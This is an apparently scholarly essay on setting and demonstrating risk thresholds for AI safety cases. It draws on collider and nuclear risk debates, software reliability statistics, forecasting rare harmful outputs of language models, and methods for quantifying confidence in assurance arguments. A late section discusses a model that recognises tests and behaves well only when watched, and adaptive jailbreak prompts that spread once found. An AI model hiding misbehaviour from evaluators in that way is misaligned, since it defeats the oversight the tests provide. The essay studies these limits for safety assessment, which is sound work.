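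*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) argues that this bound was far too loose to reassure anyone by itself. A risk of 1 in 50 million is trivial for one person, about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in a given year. But 6 billion people were alive, so the bound allowed an expected 120 deaths. Kent thinks the collider would clearly never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He argues that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number, because societies are normally averse to large losses.

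Kent then looks for a risk level consistent with existing policy. Under British radiation rules, a risk of killing about five people was unacceptable if it exceeded 1 in a million a year. The world's population was roughly a billion times larger, so the corresponding limit for killing everyone is a billion times lower, about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He also counts future people. If 10 billion people are alive at any time, each living 100 years, and humanity lasts another billion years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. That is about ten million times the number alive today, so the limit falls to about 10⁻²² a year.

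A rule from the Dutch nuclear industry leads to a similar level without counting future people. Koessler and colleagues report that it permits 10 deaths with a probability of 10⁻⁵ a year, and divides that probability by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. Extended to the world population, the rule would permit extinction with a probability between 10⁻²³ and 10⁻²² a year. The Dutch regulators had reactors in mind, and nothing suggests that they meant the rule to cover extinction.

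Kent's figures depend heavily on leaving out benefits. He accepts that a full cost-benefit analysis might show 10⁻¹⁵ to be too strict, since physics could lead to discoveries that save many lives. He doesn't think this justifies the original bound, because most people would reject 120 certain deaths even after considering what might be discovered with the collider. The public had also heard that the risk was negligible, and benefits can't make a risk negligible even if they make it worth taking.

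The 0.25% budget for AI looks extraordinary under Kent's test. If a catastrophe would kill half of the 8 billion people alive, a 0.25% chance of one means about 10 million expected deaths. Nobody would approve a project that was certain to kill 10 million people. A defender of the budget would reply that over 50 million people already die every year, and that advanced AI might save many of them. The disagreement is partly factual, about how many lives AI would save and how soon. It is also moral, because many people think that saving some lives does not entitle a company to endanger others without their consent.

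Concern for future generations could support either a lower or a higher limit on AI risk, because delaying AI would endanger them too if AI reduced other threats to humanity. Natural threats are much too small to justify the 0.25% risk budget this way. Kent cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for the impact of an asteroid 10 kilometres across. A 0.25% risk spread over 25 years is about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is ten thousand times higher. The argument could succeed only if the risk of nuclear war or some other human-made disaster were large and there were good reason to think that AI would reduce it.

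Unlike AI developers, the physicists also had well-tested theory, which suggested that killer strangelets could not exist, so the true risk may well have been zero. The 1 in 50 million was only an upper limit that one group drew from observation, and such limits depended heavily on assumptions. A second group, working from the survival of the Moon, got limits ranging from 1 in 100,000 down to about 1 in 50 billion. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts Kent's finding that such limits could miss strangelets lasting between a millionth of a second and a million years. These could destroy the Earth, but almost none of those created in space would last long enough to leave visible effects. Kent advises judging a bound by asking whether one would still proceed if the risk were exactly that high.

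He also wants society to agree on acceptable limits before a risky experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. He uses the first atomic bomb tests to show why. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said he would have stopped them if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded 3 in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculations, thought Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head".

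### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

All of these levels change meaning if a company counts only the risk that its own model adds. The figures from Anterola and colleagues show how much the answer can move. Their total for Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion a year. It is $55.9 billion for GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model released the same month, and $49.9 billion for an earlier model that never completes the simulated network attack. The marginal harm from releasing Mythos Preview could therefore be any of these:

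| Baseline | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| A world without AI-assisted attacks | $67.9 billion |
| The earlier model is already public | $18 billion |
| GPT-5.5 is already public | $12 billion |
| An equally capable model is already public | about zero |

The subtraction is crude because Anterola and colleagues vary only the success rate against large companies. Still, the model and the attackers are the same in every row. Under a limit of $15 billion, the company could release the model if the comparison were with GPT-5.5, but not if it were with the earlier model.

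Companies' published policies measure added risk against different baselines. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, according to policy text quoted by Anterola and colleagues. Amazon's policy, which Jackson and colleagues reproduce, measures help with cyberattacks against whatever research and tools are publicly available. Amazon's baseline rises each time anyone publishes a better tool, so later models can add further risk and still stay within the limit. OpenAI's fixed baseline is better for limiting the total risk. It is less useful for deciding whether to release a particular model, because withholding a model prevents little harm if anyone can download an equivalent.

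Koessler and colleagues also see a danger in counting models that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to do the same. If five companies could each cause the same catastrophe, each could truthfully claim that its own model added almost no risk.

For this reason, the researcher who proposed the 0.25% budget holds a company responsible for the risk that its AI seizes control, even if a rival's AI would have done so anyway, just as three people who shoot a man at the same moment have each killed him. This is a better rule than marginal risk for deciding what a company may impose on others. The marginal figure is still useful to a government that wants to know how much safer the world would be if one company stopped. If the others carry on, the world may be hardly any safer, and a safety case that reported only the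 marginal figure would make that small difference look like evidence of safety.

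## How much more evidence does a stricter threshold demand?

If tests are the only evidence, a threshold ten times stricter takes about ten times as many tests. Suppose a developer wants to claim that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses, and every test so far has gone well. A system with a true failure probability of b would pass n tests in a row with probability (1 − b)^n, and a worse system would have a smaller chance. The developer keeps testing until this chance has dropped to 5%, and can then claim a failure probability below b with 95% confidence. For any level of confidence C,

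(1 − b)^n = 1 − C, so n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − b).

When b is small, n is about 3/b at 95% confidence and 4.6/b at 99%.

| Claimed failure probability | Tests for 95% | Tests for 99% | Tests for 99.9% | Time for 95% at one test a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 688 | 5 hours |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 2 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 69,075 | 3 weeks |
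| Below 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 6.9 million | nearly 6 years |

Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra tests than lowering the risk bound. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes about 50% more tests, while lowering the bound from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 takes ten times as many. A developer who persuades a regulator to accept 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000 therefore avoids 90% of the testing.

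That reduction may still not be enough, because risk thresholds for AI usually cover a year or a whole deployment. Suppose a model will handle N requests in a year, and the chance of even one catastrophic failure must stay below R. The chance of failure on each request must then be below about R/N, and showing this takes about 3N/R tests. The developer therefore needs about 300 times as many tests as there will be requests if the limit is 1%, and about 30 times as many if it is 10%. The looser limit requires a tenth as many tests, but no developer can run 30 times as many tests as its customers will make requests.

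The formula also holds only if the tests are independent, so that passing one doesn't make passing the next more likely. A thousand rewordings of one question may provide little more evidence than a single test. The tests must also be a random sample of real use, and the tester must notice every failure. If an automated grader misses half of the failures, the developer needs twice as many tests to support the same claim.

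Even then, a reader of a safety case wants to know how strongly to believe the claim, and the 95% doesn't quite measure that. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, explain that the classical figure means only that software worse than b would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. The reader's belief after the tests should also depend on what they believed before. Suppose nine in ten systems of some type fail slightly more than once in 1,000 uses, and the rest fail once in 10,000. If one of them passes 2,995 tests, there is only about a 62% chance that it is one of the more reliable ones.

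### Starting from ignorance

Bayesian statistics makes the earlier belief explicit. The assessor starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what happens when the assessor knows nothing and treats every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours of testing without a failure,

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t + t₀).

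After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving another 10 hours, a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000, and about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. Aviation's limit of one failure in a billion flight-hours implies roughly an even chance of surviving a billion hours. To support that claim, the assessor would first have to watch the system run for a billion hours without a failure, which would take about 114,000 years.

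An assessor who starts with a good opinion of the system needs less testing, but then most of the final confidence comes from that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone must believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 failure-free hours of testing, that a system has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failing. In one of their examples, the person already put that chance at about 46%, so the tests raised it by only four percentage points.

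Finding and fixing faults helps, with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from the testing of a command and control system, where engineers fixed each fault as it appeared and estimated the mean time to the next failure:

| Failures so far | Total testing time | Mean time to next failure | Testing time ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
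| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold, probably because faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, which the developer can rule out only by more testing.

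### Why other evidence did not close the gap

Littlewood and Strigini also considered whether other evidence could replace the missing test hours. A developer's good track record is only weak evidence about its next system, and combining it with clean tests did not dramatically improve the result.

Redundancy looks more promising. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority, it fails only when at least two versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two versions fail in the same hour about 3 times in 100 million hours, so the developer can support a very strict claim with three modest ones.

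But the failures are not independent. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, describe an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. One reason is that different teams make mistakes on the same hard inputs. Redundancy still made systems more reliable in experiments, but a developer would have to measure how often versions fail together, which testing cannot do when joint failures are rare. If two versions failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. A developer who then assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 300.

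Mathematical proof doesn't require counting failures, but it may contain a mistake, and it covers only a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If the description leaves something out, the real system can fail in a way the proof does not cover. Bridge builders allow for such gaps by making the structure stronger than their calculations require. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable "stress" for a designer to add a margin against.

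Butler and Finelli of NASA estimated how long an engineer would wait to see one failure in a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait is over a million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000, and one failure is too few for a good estimate. They also tried extrapolating from faults already fixed. For one program, the trend suggested it would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

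They found one exception: if a system acts only once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, engineers can run enough tests in 16 days. Whether enough testing is practical depends on how many times the system will act in service and how quickly testers can reproduce each action. A language model is easy to run many times in parallel, but it also acts an enormous number of times once people use it.

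Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either relax the requirement to a level that tests can reach or give up on measuring whether the system meets it, and they found neither option appealing. Twenty years on, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still stood by their main conclusion. Faster computers could simulate far more testing, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the checking program recognised every failure. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, twenty years earlier.

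They also rejected a common reading of their work, that nobody can ever support a claim stronger than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. They suggested accepting a less strict requirement as one option, at least early in a system's life. They thought this should be treated as a political decision about acceptable risk, because the alternative is to claim more than the technical evidence can prove.

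### Assuming the worst prior that one can't rule out

Few assessors could defend a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the parts that they can defend. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives an example in which the assessor is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. Many priors fit this 75% belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after the tests.

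Here the worst prior puts the remaining 25% on failure rates just above 1 in 10,000, because those take the most clean tests to rule out. If the tests are independent, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after about 20,500 of them. That is fewer than the 29,956 in the first table because the assessor began with a fairly strong belief, so a cautious prior does not always greatly increase the number of tests needed.

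Meeting a strict threshold takes far more testing when the assessor can defend very few assumptions about how likely the software is to fail. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculated how many tests would justify 99% confidence that software will handle its next 46 demands correctly. A standard prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, required 4,602 tests without a failure. They then divided the possible failure probabilities into three broad ranges, kept only the total probability that the prior gives to each range, and assumed the worst within each. This raised the requirement to between about 39,000 and 47,000 tests, roughly ten times as many, depending on where they drew the boundaries. With one failure, the standard prior required 9,229 tests and the conservative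 ones between about 52,000 and 63,000.

A single failure can also put the target permanently out of reach. Suppose the assessor can defend some probability that the software is nearly perfect and some that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but nothing more precise. The worst prior treats "nearly perfect" as "perfect", which one failure disproves. It also treats "less than once in 1,000" as exactly 1 in 1,000, so after a failure the assessor can't justify a lower failure probability than that, however many successes follow. Software with that failure probability has a 95.5% chance of handling 46 demands correctly, so the developer could still reach a target of 95%, but no amount of testing would reach 99%.

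When Salako and Zhao let the assessor in the first example suspect that test results might cluster instead of being independent, clean tests raised confidence for a while and then lowered it. Even a system that fails once in 100,000 demands would be very unlikely to pass a million independent tests. After so many successes, the assessor should suspect that the tests are too easy, or that the checking program is missing failures. If the assessor thinks there is a substantial probability that the software has no faults, confidence levels off instead of falling. That belief may be reasonable for a simple reactor shutdown system. Salako and Zhao say that nobody can expect fault-free software in self-driving cars, which rely on machine learning, and the same seems true of large language models.

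### Estimating rare behaviour in language models

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries, while users send deployed models billions of queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to make up for part of this difference by getting more information from each test. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a query that it refused once might produce dangerous instructions on another try. Jones and colleagues estimate each query's probability of producing such instructions, which they call its elicitation probability, instead of recording only a pass or a fail.

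They then take the ten test queries with the highest elicitation probabilities and convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). Statistical theory suggests that these scores should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries needed to see a score that high. Extending the line forecasts the worst query among 10,000 or 90,000, even if the developer has tested only 1,000. The small probabilities add up over a large deployment, even if no single query is likely to succeed.

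To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 examples to predict how bad the worst query in a large set would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

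The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so if 72% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. To save computation, most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a recipe for chlorine gas, instead of the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment with full answers, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether some query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

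A method like this could cut the number of test queries a hundredfold or more, as much as a threshold a hundred times looser would. But the saving depends on the line staying straight beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most three orders of magnitude and expect it to extend further. Butler and Finelli had warned against that kind of extrapolation, because a statistical model that is accurate for moderately rare failures may be wrong for extremely rare ones, and nobody can run the experiment that would reveal the error.

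An earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), examined much smaller probabilities in a much simpler setting. It used tiny models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often random text would make a model produce one particular token (a word or piece of a word). The chosen tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton ran each model about 4 billion times to find the true values, but limited their estimation methods to 65,536 runs.

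The best methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely and then corrects for having favoured them. This fails if nobody can find such inputs. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried estimating the probability from the model's internal activity. They split the numbers computed in each run into two parts, then recombined parts from different runs to create billions of artificial runs. This did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that recombining may introduce error because it treats the two parts as independent when they may only be uncorrelated.

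More recent work studies more realistic behaviour, with mixed results. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that harm estimates from 30% of 7,725 queries reliably predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. Both parts came from the same 309 questions, each reworded 25 times, so the test is weak evidence about new kinds of query. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) finds that, across 12 models, the estimated probability of extreme resource use varies substantially with the model and the assumed mix of prompts. A developer could meet or miss a threshold depending on the mix it chose. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for finding typical examples of a rare behaviour. Even for behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity, no method was both efficient and faithful to how the behaviour normally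 occurs.

### When tests stop resembling use

All of these estimates concern queries drawn from a known source, but an attacker doesn't choose queries at random. Ordinary users might type a particular harmful prompt once in a billion queries, but if one person finds it by searching and posts it online, thousands of people can use it the next day. The original probability may have been correct, but it no longer predicts how often the prompt will be used. Jones and colleagues simulated only attackers who do not adapt to the model's answers.

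Developers can search for such prompts themselves, but Jones and colleagues note that a search can turn up behaviour too rare to occur in practice and can miss real dangers by looking in the wrong place. It also doesn't produce a probability unless the developers can work out how likely each discovered prompt was.

The way a model is used can also change without anyone attacking it. A company may connect a chatbot to its email or give it control of a laboratory, and the original tests then cover only part of what the model does. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software in 1993, when engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one setting from tests in another. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast. This could give useful warning of harms that build up gradually, but it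 offers less protection against a first failure that is already catastrophic.

The hardest case for testing is a model that recognises tests. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for clues about whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 2% chance that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Such a model would pass every test it could recognise, so clean results on those tests can't lower the 2%. They raise it slightly, because they make it less likely that the model is merely unreliable.

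As a remedy, Wu and Hilton propose constructing a range of inputs wide enough to give some small probability to anything the model could meet in use, then estimating the probability of a catastrophic action across that range. Their methods so far work only for single tokens in very small models. Until something like this works, the value of more testing depends on the threshold. If the hidden behaviour would lead to catastrophe, a developer with a 5% limit might be able to tolerate the 2% doubt, but no number of clean tests would be enough to meet a 1% limit.

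## How does doubt about the argument limit the risk that can be claimed?

After testing, a developer can still be unsure whether the tests were realistic, whether the list of scenarios was complete, or whether the analysis contains a mistake. If any of these doubts is justified, the risk may be much higher than the developer claims, so the doubt has to count towards the total risk.

When British nuclear regulators licensed Sizewell B in the early 1990s, the software in the plant's main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. After a review of the rest of the plant's safety case, the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000 instead. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recall in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (2011) that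 some of the reasoning at the time was roughly that being reasonably confident of 1 in 10,000 made it safe to treat 1 in 1,000 as true. It was unclear how much confidence this reasoning required, or how to account for the remaining doubt.

### The worst case

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had already worked out an answer. Suppose an assessor has doubt x that a system's probability of failure is below y, and won't commit to anything more detailed. Many different beliefs about the system fit that statement. The most pessimistic one puts the failure probability at y if the claim is true, which is the highest value the claim allows, and at 1 if the claim is false, so that the system is certain to fail. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

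chance of failure = (1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy.

No belief that fits the assessor's statement can give a higher expected risk, because any other belief would put some of the probability on a lower failure rate. This expected risk assumes that failure is certain if the claim is false.

To treat 1 in 1,000 as true on the strength of a claim of 1 in 10,000, the assessor needs

x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x = 0.001, so x ≈ 0.0009.

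That means 99.91% confidence in the stronger claim, much more than "reasonably confident". An assessor who was 99% confident could guarantee only that the risk is at most about 1 in 99.

Making the system better hardly reduces the confidence needed in the argument. If the assessor could claim a risk of 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10,000, the necessary confidence would fall only from 99.91% to 99.90%. Even a claim that the system never fails would need 99.9% confidence. Doubt and claimed risk enter the formula in the same way, so the doubt has to be smaller than the threshold, however good the system is.

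| Risk threshold | Confidence needed in a claim ten times stricter | Confidence needed in a claim of zero risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 99.1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 99.91% | 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 99.9991% | 99.999% |

Bloomfield and colleagues think real experts are unlikely ever to express the level of confidence in the last row, and add that nobody would believe an expert who did. Two of them had worked on a study of computers in the British nuclear industry that proposed a companion to the ALARP principle. A developer would have to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable and also be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in a claim. The industry had not formally adopted this by 2011, but by then its safety principles called for independent checks to build confidence.

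### Arguments that a catastrophe is very unlikely

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make a closely related point about global catastrophes. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a slip. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

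P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The expert has calculated only P(X given A). When that number is tiny, nearly all of the risk can come from the other term in the formula, which the expert may not have examined.

Ord and colleagues use the Large Hadron Collider as their test case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies their point to physics experiments, mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose someone trusted the argument behind such a figure enough to put the chance of a flaw at 1 in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw at another 1 in a billion. The total risk would be about 10⁻¹⁸. That is still very small, but it is 10²² times a calculated risk of 10⁻⁴⁰, and it depends entirely on two numbers that came from judgement.

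The same arithmetic matters for less extreme figures, such as the limit of 1 in 50 million on the risk of disaster from the Brookhaven collider. If the argument for that limit had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the total risk could be as high as 1 in 8 million, about six times the published limit.

In both examples, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is far below 100%. A mistake in a proof that a collider is safe only returns the assessor to whatever they would have believed without the proof, and doesn't make the collider dangerous.

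### How bad is it if the argument fails?

The x + y − xy bound does not account for this, and it is much too pessimistic for many systems. For example, a safety case might wrongly assume that staff will follow an emergency procedure, but the emergency might never happen. Bishop and colleagues themselves call the bound too conservative to be practical when it rests only on the assessor's prior belief.

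Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a less severe alternative. An assessor might be able to argue that, even if the claim is wrong, it is not wrong by more than a factor of 100. In general, if r is the highest credible risk when the claim is false,

largest permissible doubt = (threshold − y) ÷ (r − y).

For a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and a claim of 1 in 10,000, the choice of r makes an enormous difference:

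| Risk if the claim is false | Largest permissible doubt | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Certain failure | 0.09% | 99.91% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 90.9% |

A developer may therefore gain more by showing that a mistake would have limited consequences than by adding support to the main claim. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that the assumption of limited consequences is harder to defend than the worst case, and the assessor may doubt it too. It seems easiest to defend for a model that could do little damage even without safeguards. If a developer relies on safeguards around a very capable model, the argument may fail because the safeguards don't work, and then r could be high.

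Doubt can raise the expected risk considerably even without a worst-case assumption. Bloomfield and colleagues modelled an assessor whose uncertainty had a long tail of high failure probabilities. The assessor thought the most likely figure was 3 failures in 1,000 demands and was about 67% sure that the true figure was below 1 in 100. Averaged over the whole distribution, the failure probability was 1 in 100, more than three times the most likely figure.

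They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety-critical system based on a nuclear case study. Three were so doubtful that they gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their average estimate of the failure rate was still about 1 in 100. An experiment this small can't show how experts judge systems in general, but it suggests that the skewed curve realistically describes how some of them think.

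Passing tests without a failure can greatly reduce the worst-case chance of failure. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Before any tests, the worst-case chance that it fails on the next demand is about 1 in 95. After 10 tests without a failure, it is about 1 in 1,200, and after 50 it is about 1 in 1,750. The chance falls this quickly because a system that was certain to fail would not have passed even one test, so the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails rarely enough to have passed all 50 by luck.

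That result is for a single demand, and Bishop and colleagues caution against using it to calculate the chance of surviving many. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests and will then handle a million requests, and the assessor has a 1% doubt about it. A model that fails on 7 requests in a million would have a 99.3% chance of passing all the tests but a 99.9% chance of failing at least once in use. In the worst case, passing the tests barely reduces the doubt, which still adds nearly a full percentage point to the chance of at least one failure.

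### How doubt adds up inside a case

An assessor rarely has a ready-made figure for x and has to work it out from doubts about the parts of the argument, of which there may be many.

Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, includes a procedure for combining them. Assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and look for defeaters. Once they have dealt with these, they estimate the probability that each claim is true, working upwards from the evidence to the top-level claim.

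Barrett and colleagues tried this on a small fragment of the cyber misuse case. The fragment claims that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. It has three sub-claims: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff update the safety case within another five days, and they take the model offline within one day after that. Each sub-claim depends on evidence and on an assumption that makes the evidence relevant. The fragment also assumes that the three sub-claims together are enough to support the main claim. All seven of these components have to hold.

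Barrett and colleagues combined them in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven confidence levels, which is correct if the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the seven doubts and subtracts the total from 1. If every component has the same confidence p, then

product: overall confidence = p⁷

sum of doubts: overall confidence = 1 − 7 × (1 − p).

They found that 95% confidence overall requires about 99.3% in every component by either method. The same formulas give the other rows here:

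| Overall confidence | Each component, by product | Each component, by sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96.9% | 97.1% |
| 95% | 99.27% | 99.29% |
| 99% | 99.86% | 99.86% |

Those levels would be hard to reach for a claim such as "monitoring will detect every new kind of attack within a day". When Barrett and colleagues lowered confidence in the three pieces of evidence to 60%, 90% and 80%, the product method gave an overall confidence of about 20% and the sum of doubts gave zero. They chose these inputs only as an illustration, but 60% doesn't seem far too low for a monitoring system that has to recognise attacks nobody has seen before.

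The requirements are even stricter under the worst-case bound. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the claimed risk is 1 in 10,000, total doubt can be at most 0.09%. If that doubt is split equally between seven components, each needs 99.987% confidence. A complete safety case would have many more than seven components. With 100 independent components at 99% confidence each, overall confidence is only 37%.

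Barrett and colleagues point out that under these methods, adding any claim that is less than certain lowers the total score, so a thorough safety case scores worse than a careless one. A developer could raise its score by deleting an assumption from the diagram, even though the system's safety would still depend on it.

Dependence between components can make the true overall confidence higher than the product. Suppose each of the seven has 95% confidence. Multiplying gives 70%, and subtracting the seven 5% doubts from 100% gives 65%. But if a single hidden mistake would defeat all seven, and nothing else would defeat any of them, the overall confidence is 95%. In the cyber fragment, monitoring, updating and shutdown might rely on the same budget and staff, so one could well fail for the same reason as another. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but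 adding the doubts does not require it, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of their individual chances of failure.

Dependence between the steps doesn't raise the result in this fragment, though. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) reworks the example and notes that its sub-claims build on each other. For instance, the five days for updating the safety case begin when someone detects the attack. The confidence in each step is therefore already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so multiplying the figures is exact. The result is low because of the example's inputs and because every step must work, so a more sophisticated formula would not improve it.

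In other arguments, dependence can hide a weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example, with figures they say are made up, in which engineers derive both a program and the tool that checks its test results from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can then produce a faulty program and also cause the tool to approve its wrong answers. With their figures, an incorrect program would pass its tests 33% of the time. Requiring evidence beforehand that the specification is easy to test against cuts this to 13%. The example shows why an assessor should check whether a test shares a source of error with the thing it tests. An AI developer could have a similar problem if it uses one written definition of harmful behaviour both to train a model and to grade its answers.

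### Can anyone measure confidence reliably?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence and found counterexamples to nine. For two of the other three, they had no worked example they could reproduce, and the example for the third was unsuitable for building a counterexample.

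In one test, they made the evidence about one of a system's 21 hazards almost worthless, and the method's score for the safety of the whole system fell only from 0.801 to 0.765. They then relabelled 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score dropped to 0.079. With another method, they reduced confidence that the engineers had listed every hazard from 85% to 0.1%, but confidence that the system was safe fell only from 89.5% to 86.4%.

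Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the methods. The evidence consisted of appeals to the underlying mathematics, an experiment with 31 master's students, and a survey of 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that a method would make assessments more accurate. They conclude that nobody should rely on the methods to decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is much stronger evidence. They worry that people would trust a precise-looking number more than they should.

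The x + y − xy bound was not among the 12 methods. It follows from ordinary rules of probability, which they do not dispute, so their criticism does not apply to it. But someone still has to supply a value for x. If assessors can't distinguish 99% confidence from 99.9%, they can't use the formula to determine whether a system meets a threshold of 1 in 200.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples arise because the methods calculate confidence in arguments that assessors should already have rejected. Under Assurance 2.0, worthless evidence about one hazard would stop the assessment before anyone calculated confidence. Their 2025 method also multiplies by confidence in assumptions such as the completeness of the hazard list. If confidence in the other claims is 90% and confidence in the list is 85%, the result is 76.5%, and it falls almost to zero if assessors have almost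 no confidence in the list.

They have also changed their minds about the product and the sum of doubts, and no longer recommend either for general use. Both methods nearly always give low confidence in the top-level claim and take little account of how the argument works. The new method asks what the sub-claims are for. With confidence of 90%, 85% and 80% in three sub-claims, the answer could be any of these:

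| How the sub-claims support the main claim | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|
| All must hold, and their doubts may be related in any way | at least 55% |
| All must hold, and they are independent | 61% |
| Each covers a separate, equally important part of the problem | 85% |
| Each supports the whole claim, and their doubts are independent | 99.7% |

The last row describes separate argument legs, whose benefit depends heavily on whether their doubts really are independent.

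The averaging in the third row can give too much confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to a system with two hazards, which can occur separately or together. They give the three cases weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. This is reasonable if exactly one of the cases will arise and the weights are their probabilities. But the probability that all three sub-claims are true can't exceed 80%, the confidence in the weakest. Over a year of use, an AI model might face attempts at both cyber misuse and biological misuse. The safety case would then need its claims about both to be true, and an average would overstate the confidence that they are. An average could also partly hide a weak sub-claim that assessors had accepted as true, so the reply to Graydon and Holloway works better for their extreme examples than for moderate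 ones.

Bloomfield and Rushby use their figures, which they don't present as objective measurements, to compare arguments, find weak points and decide where more work would be worthwhile. For those purposes, it may be enough to know that doubt about monitoring matters more than doubt about shutdown. Comparing a system with a risk threshold is more demanding, because the absolute level of confidence has to be right.

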